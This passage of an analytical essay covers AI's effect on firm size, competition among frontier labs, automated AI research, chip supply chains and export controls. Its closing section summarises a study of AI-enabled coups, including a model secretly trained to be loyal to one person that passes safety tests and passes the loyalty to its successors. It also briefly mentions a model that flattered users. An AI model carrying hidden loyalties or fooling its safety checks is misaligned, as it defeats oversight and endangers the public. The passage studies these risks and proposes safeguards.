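A person working alone with a hundred agents therefore still has only one person's attention for deciding what to build and checking whether it works. This favours organisations with more people, unless AI can take over those steps too. The software company let AI do much of its reviewing without any visible rise in failures, though reverted changes are a crude measure of quality. Sumner relied on AI reviewers for every line, but few projects have anything like Bun's tests.

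A small group that can now make an app does not thereby gain a large company's ability to get people to use it. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. Many may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where AI may have had more effect.

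### The size of new firms

If AI makes small organisations more capable, the effect should appear early in start-ups, because they can choose staff to suit the new tools from the beginning. Imas and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning (2026), among others, which found that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than other start-ups founded at the same time. They also have fewer layers of management, and managers and junior staff each make up a smaller share of their workforce.

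That difference is real but modest. A start-up that would have had 20 employees has 15, which is still far more than a single founder. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to AI's capabilities. Founders who build a company around AI may choose businesses that need fewer people anyway, and investors may prefer companies that spend their money on compute.

Imas and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) report that developers with AI tools work in smaller groups. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), one person with AI produced work as good as two people without it. If a model can supply the specialist knowledge that people now get from colleagues, the burden of knowledge becomes a weaker reason to work in teams. Established firms have changed less. Those that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine jobs without reducing the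 total number of employees.

AI's effect on the smallest producers has so far been mostly bad. Jobs and earnings on freelancing websites fell after the new AI tools appeared, and the jobs that remained were more complex. Imas and colleagues think this is because freelancers work alone, so their work depends least on coordination, which is what AI does worst. A customer who once paid a freelancer to write a short text can now use a model instead, which makes the customer more capable but takes work from the freelancer.

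Gonzalez (2026) is more hopeful in *Organizing Intelligence*, a guide for managers that also comes from Google DeepMind and has the same title as the economists' paper. Gonzalez suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks, could let start-ups take on problems that only large, well-funded institutions can tackle today. This is a possibility rather than a finding, and the data on start-ups concern much weaker systems. Those data show companies with fewer employees rather than companies doing what only large institutions could do before.

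### What a small firm rents

Nearly all the gains described here came through tools supplied by a few large companies. Sumner used his own employer's model. The software company paid for Cursor and then for Claude Code. The developers on GitHub used Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Start-ups built around AI presumably buy most of their tools from the same companies, although some run open-weight models.

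Whether such firms are smaller depends on what one counts. Ford's $28,000 in 1903 did not include the Dodge brothers' machine shop, and a modern start-up's payroll does not include the data centres that run its agents. In the model, a company with 15 employees and 60 agents has 75 members. Imas and colleagues therefore want surveys of firms to record spending on AI alongside spending on staff. Payroll data alone could make an economy moving towards large, AI-heavy firms look like one with shrinking firms.

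AI tools still cost little compared with what they do, but the cost is rising fast. At the software company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year. If a developer costs the company $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), the tool adds about 7 percent to that cost for perhaps 46 percent more pull requests. A lack of capital is therefore not a major obstacle to using AI, and competing suppliers and open-weight models limit how far prices can rise.

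Switching between suppliers looks feasible. The software company had stopped using Cursor by February 2026, less than a year after Claude Code arrived, and its output continued to rise. But Claude Code was already in wide use there by then. A sudden change may be harder for a firm that has built its procedures around one model. Gonzalez warns that company-wide systems often tie a firm to a single model, which may also narrow the range of ideas its staff come up with.

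Losing access to AI agents would hurt a small firm most if it had used them instead of hiring people. A company with 20 engineers could go back to working more slowly, but one that had hired five and relied on agents to write and check most of its code might have nobody who understood the code well enough to fix it.

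## Whether leading AI firms keep their lead

A small company that rents its AI is safer when several suppliers compete for its business than when one is far ahead. Some economists and lawyers expect one or two firms to take most of the market for frontier models, because revenue from each successful model funds the next. Others respond that rivals catch up with every leader within months.

### The natural-monopoly argument

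An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of serving *Q* customers, the condition is

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Railways are the classic case of a natural monopoly, because a second line between the same two towns costs about as much as the first, and passengers need only one.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied this idea to AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, set out their case before arguing against it. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also expect the market for the most advanced models to become extremely concentrated, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*. The combined argument has four steps:

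1. A developer has to pay for research and training before it has any customers.
2. Each further customer costs little to serve, so the average cost falls as the firm grows, and the largest firm can charge the lowest price.
3. Customers' requests and reactions give the firm training data that its competitors lack. A better model then attracts more customers, who supply more data.
4. Revenue pays for more chips and research, so the next model is better too.

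Suppose, with invented figures, that research and training cost a firm $5 billion a year and that serving each user costs another $20.

| Users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $100 | $120 |
| 250 million | $20 | $40 |
| 500 million | $10 | $30 |
| 5 billion | $1 | $21 |

One firm could serve 500 million users for $15 billion, while two firms with half the users each would spend $20 billion in total. If the large firm charged $35 per user, it would make a profit of $2.5 billion, which it could spend on its next model. A rival with 50 million users would lose $85 per user at that price.

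Korinek and Vipra add that newcomers have trouble finding data elsewhere. By one estimate, 79 percent of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's program for collecting text. Korinek and Vipra also expect AI developers to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products, and warn that the winners could become powerful enough to shape their own regulation.

### The case against

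The argument is weaker when the fixed cost is small compared with the market. In the last row of the table, where the market has 5 billion users, one firm would spend $105 billion and two would spend $110 billion, a difference of less than 5 percent. Goldstein and Salib think the fixed cost is relatively small. They compare a cost of perhaps $1 billion for training GPT-5 with about $5 billion for serving OpenAI's users and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

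This comparison understates the fixed cost of staying at the frontier, because it leaves out the research that comes before a final training run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on compute for serving paying customers. The fixed cost is therefore high even relative to a very large market.

Their argument about imitation is stronger. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, a second railway company could soon have built the same line cheaply and competed on price. A follower also doesn't have to match the leader exactly, since a model trained with much less compute can still be nearly as good.

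Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A leading firm can therefore charge a monopoly price only for tasks that no cheaper model can do yet, and only for a short time.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which engineers can create without customers. Training too much on what users like can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. User data could become important again if models have to learn jobs that a computer can't simulate, such as an electrician's, but Goldstein and Salib think the evidence for this is weak.

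*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which either side could be right, depending on conditions. In the model, customers judge an AI model against its rivals, so each competitor's advance reduces the value of what a firm has already built. A leader that stops investing soon loses its position. But if firms learn from user data faster than the data goes out of date, a small advantage grows until one firm dominates. Zhang and Zhang tested this with simulations, so their work doesn't establish which condition holds in the real market.

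Goldstein and Salib note in passing that markets with strong network effects can stay competitive if customers can switch easily or use several products at once. They also point out that people prefer different models for different jobs, which makes it harder for one firm to serve everyone.

Even if they are right, AI production could still be concentrated in a few firms. They describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent of it as profit. No company has monopoly power, but together the four have automated about 6 percent of the world economy.

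### Changes of leader

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead as of July 2026, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

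In many of these changes, however, a company replaced its own best model. The next table lists the models that took first place from August 2025 to June 2026, with the scores Epoch AI later published.

| Month | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
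| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 |

A company can evidently stay ahead for a long time even if none of its models does. The leading model changed seven times, but the leading company changed only three times. OpenAI led for all but about three weeks of the ten months before Fable 5 came out.

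Some of the leads were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI initially scored Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Later scores put Fable 5 slightly behind, and the two models' margins of error overlap almost completely. The margins also overlap almost completely for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day and scored 0.3 points apart. With slightly different tests, Anthropic might have led for longer.

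OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held the lead at some point since February 2024. xAI may count as a fourth, since its Grok 4 has the same score as OpenAI's o3, which was released about three months earlier. Goldstein and Salib say the same four companies have had a reasonable claim to the world's best model.

It is harder for a new company to join the leading AI firms than for those firms to overtake one another. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers had just invented the Transformer and it had more money and computers than any start-up. This is good evidence that an incumbent can lose its lead. But Anthropic was the most recent young company to take a clear lead, in early 2024, and it already had the backing of Amazon and Google.

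The newer Chinese developers have entered the market below the frontier. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The record is therefore evidence against a monopoly but consistent with an oligopoly in which the lead passes among a few large firms.

### Revenue and customers

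Sales are a better test of whether customers follow the best model. Anthropic publishes its accounts, while the figures for OpenAI come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the third-quarter figure to a person familiar with the matter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* cites the technology news site The Information for the earlier figures. Anthropic's first-quarter and second-quarter figures are calculated from its half-year total and its reported growth.

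| Revenue in 2026 | OpenAI (unnamed sources) | Anthropic (company accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | about $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI, a larger rival, within a few months, although ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. This is evidence against the idea that the firm with the most users pulls steadily ahead. However, the table exaggerates Anthropic's advantage. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

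Companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its own run rate at $81 billion in a November filing and warned that growth might slow.

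OpenAI's run rate is less certain. In late September, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* that it was nearly $70 billion, but OpenAI had told investors it was about $50 billion. The higher figure counted partners' sales in full, which explains part of the difference. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, says the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said this was nearly 20 percent below the company's target.

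The same commentary includes data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies' models rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. This is strong evidence that some customers switch quickly. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a bank that has built its procedures around one model may behave very differently.

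Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is making monopoly profits. In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents described in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Asianet Newsable quotes the investor Dan Niles as saying that price competition is increasing. But losses don't rule out a monopoly later, because a firm might accept them now in the hope of outlasting its rivals.

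### Revenue into compute

A firm with better models gets more money from customers and investors to spend on chips. Anthropic's market value reached $1.8 trillion after it listed its shares in November. OpenAI, whose growth had stalled, had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a funding round but had to accept $1.25 trillion.

Epoch AI calculated where this could lead. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share after *t* years is

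share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The formula would exceed 100 percent in the sixth year, so it must fail by then.

Everyone else would have a much smaller share of the world's compute, but about 48 times as much compute as they started with, because the world total would grow 243-fold over the five years. Universities and small companies could do far more than they can today, even as they fell further behind the two leaders.

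Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and offers it as an illustration, but there were reasons to take it seriously when it was published in May. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the previous two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of the year.

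Later events make the calculation less convincing for OpenAI. Freedom Bunker cites the Wall Street Journal's estimate that the company has promised to spend about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. It has told investors to expect revenue of roughly $35 billion for 2026. OpenAI therefore depends on investors' patience, and could have to scale back its plans if another disappointing model followed GPT-6.2. The leading firms' compute also can't grow faster than the world total indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that once they used most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

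### Automated AI research

A company's researchers can also use its current model to find better training methods for the next one, which then helps them more. The company can use each new model internally before competitors can buy it, so an early lead might grow without extra spending.

With faster progress, the same delay would also leave a company further behind. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about one point a month, so a company three months behind is about three points behind. If every company progressed twice as fast, a company three months behind would be about six points behind.

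Employees leaving to start their own firms is one of the main ways in which rivals catch up. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and engineers who left older firms founded new chip companies. Automating AI research could weaken this source of competition, because firms would depend less on researchers who can leave. Companies with the most chips could also run the most copies of a model that does research. Nobody has measured these effects, but both would favour large firms.

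*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, collects what the companies report about their own research:

- Anthropic's staff, in a survey published in April 2026, estimated that its models made them about four times as productive.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
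- When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Its 2025 models had done so 50 percent of the time.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but not how much faster research is going. Programmers can produce far more code without finishing many more products, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase may have started from almost nothing. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic. Epoch AI's study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, provides some outside evidence of a real gain. Contributors added code that would have taken very high effort on about 8 percent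 of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

If AI had greatly accelerated research, the best models should be improving faster. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7.6 points in the eight months between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, or about 1.0 point a month. It rose by another 6.6 points in the next six months, to the release of Fable 5, or about 1.1 points a month. The rate of progress in released models had therefore not doubled in any lasting way by June 2026. The comparison leaves out models that companies did not release, and total compute was growing throughout.

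Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would become strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or compute. From past data, they estimate that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each extra point made research 15 percent more productive, algorithms would become about 15 percent more efficient, adding roughly 15 × 0.065, or one further point. Each gain would then produce another of the same size, so the threshold is about 15 percent.

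The current figure is probably lower than 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was close to zero. If those 16 points produced the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been ninefold.

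A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9 percent, each point gained would eventually add about 0.6 of a further point, then 0.36, and so on. A one-point lead could grow to 2.5 points before levelling off if competitors had no comparable AI. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, as at the top of METR's range, the lead would grow to 1.4 points. Competitors do have comparable AI, because they develop their own models and can buy access to others, so the real effect should be smaller still.

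Cunningham and colleagues warn that all these numbers are rough and that the benefit per point has probably been rising. They also say that researchers may run out of easy improvements, need more data, or have to wait for experiments that use a lot of compute. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow everyone, but it would hurt a small developer with good AI researchers and few chips the most.

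Progress could also accelerate only in work whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company that got ahead might then have a very large lead in those fields and almost none elsewhere. But if the loop did pass the threshold, a company with a small technical advantage could end up with far greater capabilities than everyone else. The rapid changes of leader since 2024 would then be a poor guide to the future, because they happened while the loop was still weak.

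## How states depend on and control AI capability

Even the company with the best AI model depends on chips it cannot make and has to obey the governments of the countries where it operates. Most of those governments own little AI hardware, so they depend on the same companies and suppliers.

### From lithography machine to power station

Firms in several countries work on an AI chip before anyone can train a model on it. The table shows how many firms can do each job at or near the most advanced level, and the countries where they are headquartered.

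| Step | Firms | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 1: ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Data-centre construction | dozens | many |
| Large gas turbines for power stations | 3 main suppliers: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | United States, Germany, Japan |

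A lithography machine uses patterns of light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. The company spent about two decades and more than €6 billion developing them, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory, so it pays TSMC to make them.

A firm that buys the machines still has to learn to avoid defects. If defects fall at random, with *D* on each square centimetre, the usable share of chips with area *A* is

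usable share = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Suppose an experienced factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a newcomer with the same machines has 0.5 (invented figures). If each chip measures 6.65 square centimetres, about half of the experienced factory's chips work, but only 4 percent of the newcomer's do. Engineers reduce defects by adjusting hundreds of steps over years of production, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge.

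Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two pieces of roughly that size in its best chip of 2025. For its 2026 chip it reduced them to about 4 square centimetres, which would raise the newcomer's usable share to 14 percent. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, thinks Huawei did this to waste less silicon. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy EUV machines because of export controls. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

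A processor also needs memory that supplies data quickly enough. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, and another factory joins the stacks to the processor. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's production. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026, and AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that CXMT can't buy EUV machines either.

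The last steps are less concentrated, because many firms can build a data centre and every country generates electricity, but getting enough power at one site is difficult. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues calculated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that if recent growth continued, the largest AI supercomputer would need about 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. China has an advantage at this step because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

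Money can speed up this work only so much. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to run such a factory and could buy from every supplier. China set up a third state chip fund in 2024, with about $47 billion, but it also has to develop the machines it cannot buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*, several Chinese cloud companies still call a lack of hardware their biggest constraint in deploying large models.

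### Which countries have the compute

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so a single large site could change the shares. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar, later estimate from customs records, in which 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

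Estimates of China's total compute are especially uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

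Companies own most of this hardware. In data from Pilz and colleagues, their share rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Epoch AI, using a different count, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Until 2023 the most powerful computer for AI could still be a government's. Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $600 million and had the performance of roughly 14,600 H100s. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had cost about $7 billion and was nearly 14 times as fast as Frontier. India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and Anthropic spent seven times that amount on compute in the first half of 2026. By late 2025 the Indian programme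 offered researchers and start-ups some 38,000 chips at subsidised prices.

The largest states could afford to spend far more on AI. The American government spends close to $1 trillion a year on defence, more than the capital spending that the four largest cloud companies planned for 2026. It has mostly left frontier AI to companies, whose computers it can rent and whose conduct it can regulate. India or Britain could not match the leading companies' spending so easily, and neither has much legal power over firms based in America.

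### What the United States restricts

Export controls test how much AI capability depends on concentrated hardware. If talent and good ideas were enough, a country could lose access to the best chips and keep up anyway. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and by late 2026 the controls covered four things:

- Chips. China cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips. With a licence, it can buy the H200, which is two generations behind Rubin.
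- Chipmaking machines, above all those that use EUV light.
- High-bandwidth memory.
- Remote access to chips in other countries.

The US Commerce Department added a restriction on remote access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, because Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100's is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

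With 760 chips, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have taken about five months instead of 57 days. A company could not avoid the limit by splitting a run across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule can also apply to chips already in place. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), commercial recommender systems are exempt, and most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Officials think buyers in those countries are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Trade records give this some support, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

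Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many they approve.

Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China have stopped for now, and the Chinese government is partly responsible. The United States began to consider export licences for the H200 in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October 25, but on November 17 it said it had stopped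 shipping them and gave no reason.

China had restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock equals about two-thirds of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

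China can also restrict supplies to other countries. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but could reimpose controls on rare earths. Chipmakers and other manufacturers need these materials, so each country has some power to hurt the other's industry.

### What the controls have achieved

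China is years behind the United States in AI chips but only months behind in models. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. A Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese models, by contrast, have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

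Chinese developers could stay that close partly because they relied on foreign chips. They bought some before the rules tightened, rented others abroad and probably used smuggled ones. Research described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The short lag is therefore weak evidence of what China could do with its own hardware alone. Better methods also helped, as DeepSeek showed, but nobody has separated their effect from that of foreign chips.

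Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* provides some evidence for this, finding that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China while official Nvidia exports were paused. But Chris McGuire, a former American security official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up and that American export controls should stay. McGuire has the better case for the next few years, because Huawei's output is limited more by a shortage of memory than by a shortage of customers. Over a longer period, Huawei's extra sales in China could pay for the research it needs.

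### A delay or a lasting gap

The value of export controls also depends on what a rival wants to do with AI. Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls only delay a rival on measures of performance that have an upper limit, but can preserve a lead on measures that don't.

An illustration shows how long the delay might be. Suppose a useful capability appears at a fixed amount of effective compute, which the leader has just reached, and its rival has a tenth as much. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the same point after

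delay = ln 10 / ln *g*

years. With the earlier figures for a developer on a fixed budget, better chips and algorithms together make *g* equal to 3.92, and the delay is 1.7 years. If controls prevent the rival from getting better chips, *g* falls to 2.8 and the delay grows to 2.2 years. Only a complete halt in the rival's progress would make the delay permanent, and Chinese developers can learn from published research as well as their own.

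For some dangerous uses, such as automating a phishing campaign, most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough. In such cases, controls give defenders time to prepare. In a long contest between attackers and defenders, or in scientific research, further improvement may remain useful, and the leader moves ahead while its rival catches up with the old standard. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports President Trump's suggestion that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, which amounts to a policy of preserving China's lag.

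### Ding on adoption

Some technologies, such as electricity and computers, are useful in nearly every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains most from these by spreading them through its whole economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He criticises the common view that a country becomes powerful mainly by dominating new industries early and collecting most of the profits.

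In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in American industry, and the training of many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so partly to the faster spread of computers through the American economy.

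If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead at the frontier matters much less than how many hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. A country could get most of the benefit from open-weight models that somebody else trained. But Ding studied only a few cases, and the countries in them differed in many other ways. The technologies he studied also spread slowly, whereas a leader whose AI speeds up its own research might gain a decisive advantage before the rest of the economy had adopted anything.

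Chips matter on his view too, because running AI for a whole economy takes a great deal of inference, which Chinese cloud companies that lack hardware struggle to provide. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That suggests slower adoption in China, though revenue leaves out much of the use of free models and reflects lower Chinese prices.

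### A ruler who needs fewer people

Governments also depend on their own citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for cooperation, so that a small group or even one person could take control of a country, including an established democracy.

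They are concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as military planning, weapons development and hacking. The plotters would most likely be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, and they could proceed in three ways:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems and robots that obey one person above the law. Competition with other countries pushes the armed forces to adopt these systems quickly. When the illegal order comes, there is nobody left to refuse it.
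- Somebody at an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model passes its safety tests and helps to build its successors, which inherit the loyalty. The plotter waits until the government and the armed forces depend on these systems.
- A few people gain sole access to the most capable AI, perhaps because automated research has put one company far ahead. They use many copies of it to plan, to persuade, to break into computers and to design weapons, until they are strong enough to take power.

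Davidson and colleagues propose that developers include rules against helping with coups in their models' instructions, protect the models against tampering, and let independent experts check the models and their training data for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share information and access with several independent organisations, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, set rules for its lawful use, and give legislatures enough expertise to supervise it. If a country merges its AI projects, they recommend designing the combined project so that no single leader can take it over.

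Governments have already discussed a much weaker safeguard. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to the American account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A coup led by one person would meet that condition. The protection in 1991 came from the many people in the chain of command, any of whom could refuse.

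The main doubt about the argument is how soon AI could replace enough people. Software can draft orders and watch opponents, but holding a capital city would still take soldiers or many reliable robots. Somebody has to build and repair those robots, and their chips come from other countries, whose governments could cut off supplies. However, a ruler could stockpile parts and might need the robots only long enough to crush the opposition. Even AI that handled only surveillance and administration would reduce the number of people whose loyalty the ruler needs.

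Rivals might also have AI nearly as good. With competitors a few months behind, sole access to the best model would be brief unless automated research extended the lead. Such competition is a good safeguard against the third route but does little against the first, because a commander who already controls a country's only robot army doesn't need better AI than foreign companies have.

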